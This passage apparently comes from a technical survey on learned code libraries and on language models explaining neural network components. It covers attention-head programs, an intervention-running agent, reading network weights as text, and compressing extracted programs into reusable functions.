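With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover looks better when both systems get the same number of attempts, but it is never clearly ahead at equal cost. High costs limited the tests of these two models to small samples. The released code also loads every test problem into the lemma-writing part of LEGO-Prover in advance, and it's unclear whether this helps or hurts.

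Berlot-Attwell and colleagues doubt that language models can build a good library through prompting alone. They suggest adding a symbolic compressor, as LILO does with Stitch. This would rule out the most extreme failure, because Stitch normally creates a function only from code that occurs several times. But *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design (2025)*, which uses language models to compress collections of code, warns that more compression may not mean more reuse. Sesterhenn and colleagues also cite work in which a simpler method, fine-tuning a language model and sampling from it repeatedly, clearly outperformed LILO.

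### What changes with newer models

More recent systems do reuse their libraries directly. In *SEAR* (2026), language models write programs that control robots and save useful pieces of code as skills. On the first half of one set of tasks, Anthropic's Opus imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times, while the other models reused between 26 and 126. Some skills also carried over to a different robot simulator, where twelve of them appeared in 52% of the programs that Opus wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol imported skills from the first simulator only three times, and two other models never did.

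Stronger models may also build better libraries. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o accumulated more skills than the much newer GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because it tended to store solutions to single tasks.

Model strength isn't the whole explanation, though. In *SkillAny* (2026), the older GPT-4.1 used learned skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website. Tasks on a shopping site or a map probably share many more steps than competition mathematics problems do, which fits the suspicion that TroVE's questions offered little to reuse.

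High reuse doesn't prove that the library improves results. *LAGO* (2026) reports that its agents took 78.8% to 86.4% of their procedures from a library instead of creating new ones. But it cautions that these percentages measure retrieval, and that a retrieved procedure may help only because it gives the prompt a useful structure.

Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, provide stronger evidence of a benefit. Their system, EvoLib, stores functions, solved subproblems and written lessons, and merges similar entries. To decide which entries to offer again, it estimates how much better the model does with an entry $z$ in its prompt, averaged over tasks:

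$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid z \text{ in the prompt}] - \log \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid z \text{ not in the prompt}]$$

The score is the model's own estimate of how good its solution is, so EvoLib doesn't need the correct answers. With equal token budgets, it reached 40.8% on a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 37.2% for choosing the best of many independent attempts. On competition mathematics, the figures were 77.4% and 74.2%.

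Xu and colleagues also tested EvoLib with a separate library for each programming problem. LEGO-Prover had solved only one fewer problem after the same change. EvoLib did worse without a shared library, especially with larger budgets. These experiments used GPT-4o and o4-mini, so managing the library better can help even without the newest models. But EvoLib's entries include advice and examples as well as functions, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from direct reuse.

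Libraries can also grow too large. In the *SEAR* experiments, final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the available skill modules. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes a study of 38 task-model pairs in which every skill written for the task improved the results. When researchers enlarged these helpful sets to 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. The review notes that these cases were selected and don't show the typical effect. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports benefits from discarding many of the abstractions its learner considers. The learner's library was about half the size of a competing system's, and the learner did better both when it returned to earlier environments and when it faced new ones.

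The most detailed comparison of libraries built by current models comes from Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* One model designs a library from a specification, and three weaker models use it to write programs for 242 problems. Simplicity compares these programs with an expert's solutions, with 100 as the highest possible score:

| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per problem |
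|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| Written by people | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Designed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

The best libraries made programs much simpler but hardly changed how many tests the programs passed. They also made the programs more expensive to write, perhaps because the models had to read the library first. Orlanski and colleagues chose problems with many chances for reuse and told the models to rely on the library, so models would probably use libraries less in ordinary work.

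Even under these conditions, the models often rewrote code that they could have reused. In a sample of 180 solutions, 41% of the rebuilt lines duplicated functions that were already in the library but were hard to find or implemented incorrectly. More capable models made better use of libraries written by people. When instructed only to write short code that used the library, GPT-5.6 Luna did not open the library in 24% of trials. It tends to search for the function names it would predict, so it misses useful functions with unfamiliar names.

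## Can language models write good explanations of network components?

A language model can describe a network's components in ordinary Python instead of building a library. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this on every attention head in four language models: BERT-base and GPT-2 small (144 heads each), Llama-3B (672) and TinyLlama (704). This produced 1,664 Python functions, one for each head.

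### From an attention map to a function

On a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head produces an $n \times n$ table of weights. Row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention among the tokens of the sentence, and every row adds up to 1. The head computes this table from its queries $Q$ and keys $K$, vectors of length $d_k$ that it derives from the residual stream:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

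The Python function has to produce roughly the same table from the text of the sentence alone.

Hayes and colleagues ran the four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded each head's tables. They put the strongest 2.5% of the weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write the function. One prompt describes a head in GPT-2's first layer. In a sentence that begins "He followed me everywhere!", almost every listed token gives at least 97% of its attention to itself, so a good function would return a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

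The vocabulary is open, but the prompt steers the model toward positional patterns such as "attend to the previous token", grammatical patterns, and mixtures of the two. It also provides spaCy and NLTK, packages that can analyse a sentence's grammar.

To score a function, Hayes and colleagues compare its table $\hat{A}$ with the real one using *intersection over union*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

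Take a sentence of two tokens in a model like GPT-2, where tokens can't attend to later ones. The first token has to give all its attention to itself. Suppose the second gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the program predicts an even split:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.2}{1 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.5} = \frac{1.7}{2.3} \approx 0.74.$$

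The two tables agree on 1.7 of the 2 units of attention, or 85%. Because every row sums to 1, tables that agree on a share $s$ of the attention score $s/(2-s)$. A score of 70% therefore means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

Claude revises each function once. Hayes and colleagues show it the sentences on which the function scored best and worst, with the real and predicted weights side by side. They then keep the original or the revision, whichever scores higher on held-out sentences. Building the whole library took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

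### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues also tried the programs in their library on heads other than the ones they were for, and recorded the best score for each head. They report the averages twice, with different values:

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program in the library, main text | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| Best program in the library, appendix | 61% | 67% | – |
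| Program written for that head, appendix | 46% | 28% | – |

The abstract gives a median "as high as 70%", and the discussion mentions averages of up to 99%. The library also has under 1,000 programs in the abstract but 1,664 in the text. Hayes and colleagues don't explain these differences, so it's safest to say that the best programs average between 60% and 80%. The programs fit BERT's heads much worse. BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns.

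The main text also concludes that heads in larger models are easier to describe. The appendix casts doubt on this, because it describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's as more often high.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (all but six) and 99.9% of TinyLlama's (all but one), the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. A program written for one head often describes many others, which suggests that heads share a set of functions. When a language model sorted the programs into six categories, programs that attend to the first token dominated GPT-2's early layers, and grammatical ones were more common in the middle layers.

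Claude's explanations of individual heads were poor. The program written for a given TinyLlama head was the best one for that head only about once in 704 heads, which is the rate expected if the best program were drawn at random from the 704 written for that model. Near-duplicates in the library could explain some of this, because a good program can score slightly below a near-copy of itself. But they can't explain why the heads' own programs averaged 28% while the best ones averaged 67%. Claude was more useful for generating varied candidates than for interpreting the data it was given, and much of the performance came from searching the library.

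### Replacing heads and deleting them

A program can predict a head's attention without capturing what matters about it, so Hayes and colleagues also tested causal replacement. In each model, they replaced the heads' attention tables with the ones the programs produced, starting with the heads whose programs fit best and gradually adding the rest.

They first measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It rose by as little as 16% on average when they replaced a quarter of the heads. When they gave each head a program from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This is a weak control, because a wrong program makes a head fetch the wrong information, which can be worse than fetching nothing.

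Deleting the head is a stricter control. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the best-fitting heads are *attention sinks*, which direct most of their attention to the first token and contribute little.

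They then gave the altered models six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Replacing 30–40% of the heads barely affected the scores, so they conclude that the programs capture almost everything those heads do.

The deletion results undercut this conclusion for GPT-2 and TinyLlama. Replacing heads with programs scored almost the same as deleting them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. When deleting a head scores about as well as replacing it, the score isn't evidence that the program does the head's job. Each test also had only 200 questions, giving a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so it could have missed small differences. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3B, where replacing heads with programs scored better than deleting them.

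Even in the perplexity results, a program could beat deletion by restoring a constant vector, without predicting anything about how the head responds to different words. In these models, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, because nothing comes before it. A program that makes every token attend there therefore adds the same vector at every position in the sentence. Deletion removes that vector, which later layers may rely on. Giving every head the same first-token program would have tested this explanation.

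A program can also score high and still miss the only interesting thing a head does. For example, a head might give 90% of its attention to the first token and use the other 10% to find the subject of a verb. A program that always attends to the first token would score 0.9/1.1, or 82%, which is above the average for Llama-3B, but it wouldn't describe how the head finds the subject. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex.

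### What an attention program leaves out

An attention program predicts which tokens a head attends to, but not what information the head copies from them. The same program would describe two heads that both attend to the previous token, even if one copies the token's identity and the other its part of speech. When the program replaces a head's attention pattern, the head's own weights still determine what it copies, so a successful replacement can't explain that part of the head.

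The program also gives little information about how the network computes the pattern. A head in the tenth layer reads from a residual stream that nine earlier layers have written to, whereas its program starts from the sentence. If the program calls spaCy to find the subject of a verb, that call replaces whatever the earlier layers did to find it, much as describing a sorting network as `sort` leaves out how it sorts. spaCy's parser is usually a trained neural network itself, so the explanation would contain another unexplained network.

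The D-RASP programs of Huang and colleagues fill both gaps, since `select` compares variables inside the network and `aggregate` specifies what information moves. But they work only for small networks whose layer normalisation can be simplified. Attention programs can be applied to models with billions of parameters because they explain much less about each head.

### An agent that runs experiments

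A researcher has to intervene on a component to find out what it does with its inputs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) introduces HYVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), an agent that designs and runs intervention experiments. Given an already located circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, HYVE explains the circuit one component at a time. Its explanations are in English, so a researcher can't run them in place of a component as they could a Python function.

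For each component, HYVE first writes code to record the component's activity and summarises the results. It then proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention that could refute it, such as replacing the component's output with its output on another input. If the hypothesis fails, HYVE proposes another, up to three in total. After going through all the components, it assigns each one a role and describes the task that the circuit performs.

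Grading these explanations requires networks whose mechanisms people already know. Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made by compiling RASP programs into weights and then retraining them. The retraining made the weights look more like those of ordinary networks but kept each step of the program in a known component. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 163 components with five possible roles:

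| Role | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

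One of the networks outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE found that the MLP in the first layer produces nearly the same output for every token except "x", for which the output is very different. It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with the output for a "c", and the network's answer changed almost exactly as if the token itself had changed. The reverse swap worked too. HYVE correctly labelled the MLP an indicator.

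HYVE was less successful with the attention head in the next layer. It correctly described the head as computing the running fraction, but added that the head attends mainly to positions containing "x". The head actually attends equally to all positions so far and averages the MLP's signal, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. If it attended only to the x's, the average would always be 1. HYVE's experiment couldn't catch this mistake because it only removed the head's normal signal and measured how the output changed. The result shows that the head matters, but not where it attends, because both accounts predict the same result.

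### Where the experiments go wrong

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models:

| | Correct role | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Guessing from component type alone gets most roles right, so the role scores are weak evidence of good explanations. HYVE has access to each component's type, MLP or attention head, and the two types never share a role in this benchmark. Calling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of 163 roles right (64%) without any experiments, and Qwen's 67% is barely better. The description scores, which never exceed 0.59, are more informative because describing a component requires identifying what it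 does in its particular network.

We also can't learn much about mechanisms from task accuracy, because HYVE can often guess the task from the input-output examples. It is even instructed to trust the examples over its own findings if they conflict. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HYVE's procedure. Claude Code matched HYVE's task accuracy of about 77%, although it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

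The stronger models' hypotheses were usually reasonable. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater judged that 16 hypotheses from each of the three proprietary models followed fully from what HYVE had observed. Most failures came later, during validation. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but its code crashed nearly half the time. Claude's code almost always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. Human raters scored GPT-5.4's plans 1.71 out of 2 on average and Claude's 1.24, though they agreed only moderately about which plans were sound.

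Ordinary programming errors, such as tensors of the wrong shape, caused most of the crashes, and newer models should make fewer of them. Badly designed experiments are harder to notice because they run normally and seem to support the hypothesis.

Skipping all validation lowered Claude's role accuracy from 79% to 73% and Gemini's from 76% to 69%. Much of HYVE's score therefore comes from its first guess. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct guess should not count as a mechanistic explanation without an intervention.

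### Adding three numbers in Llama

The benchmark's networks are tiny and built to follow a program. As a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues gave HYVE part of the circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to answer questions like "A+B+C=". They chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand. Researchers first described the circuit after the reported training cutoffs of the models writing the explanations, so those models were less likely to be recalling a published explanation.

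Five of the components are attention heads that carry numbers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Switching off the main head for A cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%, and switching off the main head for B cuts it to 37%. For C, accuracy falls only to 75%, because two other heads can take over.

With Claude, HYVE first hypothesised that one of those backup heads was a main carrier of C, since it attended mostly to C. Switching the head off had no effect, so HYVE rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup and switched it off together with the other two heads that carry C, and accuracy fell sharply. Without the first intervention, the attention pattern would have led to a plausible but wrong explanation.

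Khan and colleagues also included four late components that seem to matter but don't. These components give the correct answer high scores under the *logit lens*, a technique that translates a component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. The correct answer is among the last MLP's top five tokens 57% of the time, but removing that MLP leaves accuracy at 99%.

Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated attention patterns and logit-lens scores as proof of a causal role. Gemini had the highest task accuracy and description quality on the benchmark's small synthetic circuits, so success there may not carry over to a real model. But this test covered only one circuit, and people had already found the relevant components,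 which is a large part of the work.

### Reading weights as text

HYVE studies a network by running it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a language model could study a network without running it. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools. It answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

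A day later, Goedecke (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that this is easier than it sounds. Each input to the network is a cell in a small grid, and the prompt labels the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". A few lines of Python turn the first layer's weights into a heatmap, in which Breakout's paddle shows up as a horizontal line along the bottom.

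In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested how much Astra could recover beyond this layout. They first confirmed the original finding. Astra named the game in all 12 attempts on four networks and did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on three games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it got the rules wrong. It described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them, and "do nothing" as an action to avoid.

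Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a similar test on image classifiers, where the inputs have no helpful labels. He trained small networks on five sets of images and gave Claude Opus 5.5 each network's roughly 125,000 weights as text, rounded to three decimal places. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the network. It had to identify which images the network was trained on and, in some trials, what each output stood for.

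Claude was good at local arithmetic. For example, it correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps in one network. These networks keep a running average of how much each channel varies. The average starts at 1, and each training step keeps 90% of the old value, so $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value remains after three steps. Claude noticed that this network had values near 0.729.

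Claude did much worse at saying what the numbers meant. One of the five datasets was CIFAR-10, a popular collection of photos of vehicles and animals. Claude recognised it and saw that the output weights fell into two groups. To test whether Claude had traced these groups back to visual features, Ahmed reordered the network's outputs, which changes the order of the labels but not the computation. Claude still found the vehicle group in its new position, but it named the outputs according to CIFAR-10's usual order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, for example describing automobile and truck as deer and horse.

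Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It said with 70% confidence that the network had learned from animal photos. It correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours a particular output, but it called that output "frog" when the output meant "trees".

Ahmed ran most conditions only once and never asked Claude to compute a network's output for a specific image, so the study doesn't show that Claude can't trace a computation. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. Claude often wrote that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the ones between.

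*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a small language model trained to read the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to simulate a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, about what it would get by ignoring the MLP's weights. When it only multiplied by one weight matrix at a time and ordinary code handled the steps in between, accuracy on new networks reached 99%. The model could therefore read the weights but couldn't chain the operations together. Explaining a network is a different task from simulating it, but it also requires following a computation through several steps.

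### Turning weights back into Python

Code can do some of that chaining for a general-purpose model too. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate a Breakout network into Python. The models had the network's weights and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

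The two models also described the mechanism the same way. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. In every state tested, the models also matched much weaker networks, including one that scored only 1 point, so knowing how to play Breakout well can't explain their success.

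This is the most complete explanation that any of these studies obtained from a language model, since it covers the whole network, runs as code and identifies the internal steps. But Astra had written the network's weights itself, by planning a strategy and encoding it in numbers. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many units act as simple on/off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small. Goworek and colleagues tried decompiling only networks that language models had written, so each one had a short program behind it to recover, which a trained network may not have.

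## Could a library be learned from programs extracted from networks?

MIPS and the D-RASP decompiler begin every extraction with the same hand-written operations, so finding a "previous token" step in one transformer doesn't make it easier to find in the next. Library learning might change that. DreamCoder's method would allow its programs to describe trained networks instead of solving programming tasks.

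The combined procedure would go like this:

1. Extract programs from a set of training networks, using a starting language such as D-RASP.
2. Compress the programs with a system like Stitch and add the resulting functions to the language.
3. Extract again with the larger language, including from networks on which the first attempt failed, and go back to step 2.
4. Freeze the library and test it on networks trained for tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

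In DreamCoder's formula for choosing a library, a network $N$ replaces the task, and the fit term becomes $P[N \mid \rho]$, which measures how well a program $\rho$ reproduces the network. In D-RASP, the learned functions would help name matrices and MLPs. If a language model is the proposer, they would go into its prompt. The final test should compare the learned library with the starting language alone and with a hand-written library, using the same search budget for each. The learned library would have to provide names for more operations without lowering match accuracy, and its functions would have to pass causal replacement tests.

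Nobody seems to have published a run of the whole cycle, so the case for it rests on analysis and some indirect evidence. Two projects cover parts of it. *MechRL* (2026) trains one agent to find circuits by removing connections from a network's computation graph. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent also finds circuits for new ones. Experience with some circuits can therefore help with others, but the agent reuses a search procedure, not a set of named operations. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses a compiler to turn many RASP programs into transformer weights, then trains another network to translate the weights back into programs. This resembles DreamCoder's practice of training its guide on invented tasks. But the vocabulary stays fixed, and the compiled weights lack the messiness of weights produced by ordinary training.

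### One shared step, priced by Stitch

The D-RASP program for copying a string begins by recording, at each position, the token just before it. In Stitch's notation, that step is

```
(aggregate (select pos pos prev) token)
```

where `prev` is the matrix that picks out the preceding position. The fragment has six symbols and five applications, so it costs 605.

Suppose two extracted programs contain exactly this fragment. Stitch can name it and replace each copy with a single symbol. But `prev` is itself a name from a hand-written list. What training produces is a table of numbers, and two networks are very unlikely to learn the same numbers. If the programs contain `M1` and `M2` instead of `prev`, the most they share is `(aggregate (select pos pos m) token)`, with the matrix `m` as an argument:

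| | Both programs contain `prev` | Each has its own matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy before rewriting | 605 | 605 |
| Each copy afterwards | 100 | 201 |
| Saved by rewriting both | 1,010 | 808 |
| Cost of the definition | 605 | 605 |
| Net saving | 405 | 203 |

(The last figure rises to 303 if argument variables are free.) The function in the right-hand column describes only how the parts connect, with positions compared to positions and then a token fetched. It doesn't specify which token, so it would apply equally well to a head that fetches the first token or the one three places back.

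More networks wouldn't help, because the function would still leave each matrix unexplained. Each network adds 404 to the saving, so ten networks with ten different matrices give a net saving of 3,435.

Counting a whole matrix as one symbol also makes the saving look more significant than it is. With 150 positions, `M1` contains 22,500 numbers. If each number added 100 to the description length, the matrix alone would add 2.25 million, and a saving of 203 would hardly matter. Any substantial reduction in description length has to come from the matrices.

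### Rounding the matrices, or grouping them

Rounding each matrix to the nearest known form restores the match and lets Stitch recover the meaning in a second round. Suppose seven programs fetch tokens by position, four using `prev` and the other three each using a different shift. Stitch first chooses the wiring function, which saves 2,223, over the specific previous-token function, which saves 1,415. Once the wiring function is in the library as `f`, the expression `(f prev)` occurs four times, and naming it saves another 203.

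But the list of known forms is the hand-written vocabulary that the library was meant to replace. Rounding also fails for Huang and colleagues' sorting network, whose `select` matrix does not resemble any form on their list.

An alternative is to compare the learned matrices with each other. If several networks learn similar matrices, one symbol can represent them all, even if no one has seen the pattern before. There is some evidence that this could work. In their experiment with ten random seeds per task, Huang and colleagues also compared the matrices of networks that kept the same connections after pruning. The average correlation was 0.96 for sorting, 0.94 for copying strings without repeated tokens, and 0.67 for reversing them. These comparisons are all within a task, but a library needs matrices to match across tasks, which is harder.

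Correlation is also the wrong measure of similarity here. Attention weights come from a softmax, which ignores any constant added to a whole row of scores. The rows (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2) therefore produce identical attention, so the comparison should subtract each row's average first. But doubling a row changes the attention. The scores (3, 1, 0) put 84% of the attention on the first item and (6, 2, 0) put 98% there, even though the two rows are perfectly correlated. It would be safer to swap a group's average matrix into each network and accept the group only if match accuracy does not fall much. Someone would still have to work out what each group's matrix does, but only once.

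### Few programs, and none of them exact

Extraction from networks has produced far fewer programs than the 250 in each of Stitch's graphics datasets. In the experiment with ten seeds for each of eight tasks, Huang and colleagues decompiled 56 of 80 networks. Removing duplicates within each task leaves only 18 programs, most of them a few lines long.

The duplicates would make the library worse. If all ten identical programs for finding the most frequent letter went into the corpus, Stitch would store the entire program as a function only because the same network was trained ten times. Each task should count once, so the corpus needs more tasks rather than more seeds. Small transformers take little compute to train, but the decompiler works mainly on networks that generalise to longer inputs, so a library built from its successes would describe the networks that were already easy to explain.

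The programs are also approximate. DreamCoder's solutions to most kinds of task either pass or fail, whereas an extracted program might agree with its network on 94% of inputs. The fit term $P[N \mid \rho]$ then has to include a penalty for each disagreement. A simple choice is to assume that the network departs from the program at random on 5% of inputs. With ten possible answers, each agreement contributes $\ln 0.95 \approx -0.05$ to the score, and each disagreement contributes $\ln(0.05/9) \approx -5.19$. Turning one disagreement into an agreement therefore raises the score by 5.14, while adding an operation chosen from ten equally likely ones lowers it by $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

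On a sample of 100 inputs, a gain of one percentage point in match accuracy justifies two extra operations. On 1,000 inputs, the same gain justifies 22. The size of the test sample would then determine how much detail gets into the programs, and therefore into the library. A researcher could instead set the number of operations allowed per percentage point by hand, but it's hard to see what would make one number correct.

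Approximate matching also removes Stitch's guarantee that a rewritten program computes exactly what the original did. If a shared matrix only resembles the ones it replaces, each rewrite can add errors, so each program needs to be tested against its network again.

### The same step in two places

Two networks can compute the same thing in forms that a compressor doesn't recognise as equal. DreamCoder's refactorings only apply functions and substitute variables, as *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) notes, and D-RASP has other equalities. Since `aggregate` takes a weighted average, any linear function $f$ can go before or after it:

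$$\mathrm{aggregate}(s, f(v)) = f(\mathrm{aggregate}(s, v)).$$

Doubling some numbers and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging and then doubling. One network might apply $f$ before its attention head and another might apply it after. Stitch would find little in common between the two fragments, while *babble* could merge them if someone supplied the equation.

An equation that improves compression by merging the two programs can also erase a difference that matters for mechanism extraction. The programs have the same outputs, but $f$ happens in different places in the two networks, and an interchange intervention could distinguish them. Researchers therefore need to keep the original programs alongside the compressed ones.

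The form of a program also depends on the extraction settings. Huang and colleagues pruned 21 networks at several strengths and compared the runs that kept match accuracy above 90%. For ten networks, all of these runs gave the same program, while for the others the program varied with pruning strength. One could store all the acceptable versions and have the compressor select among them, much as Ren and colleagues did with alternative analyses of jazz chords.

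### Learning the proposer's habits

The attention programs that Hayes and colleagues generated would make a much larger corpus, with 1,664 functions, but one language model, Claude, wrote them all. Each function has to split a sentence into tokens, create a table of the right size and make its rows add up to 1, and Claude probably writes these lines in much the same way every time.

Suppose this boilerplate has size 1,000 by Stitch's measure and appears in every program. Naming it saves $1{,}664 \times 900 - 1{,}000$, or about 1.5 million. Naming a fragment of the same size that captures a real pattern in 40 heads saves 35,000. Because Stitch maximizes this saving, it would select the boilerplate first, and the library would describe how Claude writes Python.

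Boilerplate is easy to spot, but a tendency for Claude to explain heads in terms of, say, subjects and verbs regardless of the data would be harder to detect. Such a tendency is a real possibility, given how rarely a program was the best one for the head it was written for. Hayes and colleagues compared the programs with random and uniform attention, and the best programs fit much better. That rules out chance as an explanation for the fit, but it doesn't explain why a fragment recurs across the corpus.

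*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows a language model falling back on its expectations. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, trained on Python, romanised Japanese and English. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the attention head that measurements had identified as copying tokens, but it also said that the training language was English. Claude got the structural part of the answer from the weights and apparently assumed the language. A library compressed from such answers would contain both kinds of claim without marking which came from the weights.

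D-RASP also produces recurring patterns of its own, even though it involves no language model. It always translates an attention head into `select` and `aggregate`, so the pattern `(aggregate (select a b m) c)` appears in every program that contains a head. Making this pattern a four-argument function adds 605 for the definition and saves 101 per use, so there is a net saving from the sixth use. But the function would reflect only the fact that transformers have attention heads.

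A control could separate these habits from the networks' structure. The researcher would run the same pipeline on targets that contain no real mechanism, or only part of one, and see which functions turn up anyway. For attention programs, there are several possible targets:

| What the proposer receives | What is left to find | Which functions become suspect |
|---|---|---|
| No attention data, just a request for plausible programs | Nothing | Any that also appear here |
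| Real attention tables paired with the wrong sentences | Patterns of position, such as "previous token" | Those about words or grammar |
| Real tables with the weights in each row shuffled | How concentrated the attention is | Those about words, grammar or position |
| Tables from an untrained network | Effects of the architecture | Any that also appear here |

If the two corpora are the same size, the researcher can score a function by subtracting what it saves on the control programs from what it saves on the real ones. The boilerplate saves the same amount in both, so it scores zero. A pattern that occurs in 40 real programs and two control programs still scores $38 \times 900 = 34{,}200$.

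Shuffled tables are probably a better control than untrained networks. Kundu included ten untrained networks as a check, and Claude correctly identified all ten. This suggests that Claude can read weights, but a proposer that identifies its input as noise may write an unusually simple program, in which case the control corpus won't reflect how it normally writes programs.

The final and decisive test compares how well two libraries of the same size guide extraction on held-out networks, one learned from the real programs and the other from the control programs. If the control library helps just as much, the procedure has learned a convenient programming style rather than anything about networks.

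### Asking a neural guide what to keep

The closest thing to a library learned from a network comes from DreamCoder's neural guide. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth, 2024) changes only how DreamCoder chooses new functions. It picks the candidate that would be most useful to the guide, rather than the one that best compresses past solutions.

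The guide assigns a probability $q$ to each program $\rho$ for a task $x$, and to each fragment $f$ of that program. If $f$ occurs $n$ times in $\rho$, the benefit of having it ready-made is

$$\frac{n \log q(f \mid x)}{\log q(\rho \mid x)}.$$

For example, if the guide assigns a program a probability of $10^{-6}$ and a fragment that occurs once in it a probability of $10^{-4}$, the fragment accounts for 4/6 of the difficulty of writing the program. The method averages this benefit over tasks and known solutions, giving more weight to fragments and programs with higher probability under the guide. If the guide has learned nothing and assigns all functions equal probability, the criterion reduces to a fragment's size times a weighted count of its uses, which is close to ordinary compression.

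Palmarini and colleagues compared the two versions in six domains, with 54 to 128 training tasks in each. There was little difference in text editing. At its widest, the new version's lead over DreamCoder on test tasks was 13.25% in list processing and more than 17% in block towers, curve fitting and drawing. Each system was run three times for ten cycles of learning, and the gap mostly narrowed by the end. Still, the two systems had solved similar numbers of training tasks, so the better choice of functions probably explains much of the lead.

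The advantage was largest when there were few solutions to learn from, and mechanism extraction also has few. The guide can help when solutions are few because it has also trained on invented tasks.

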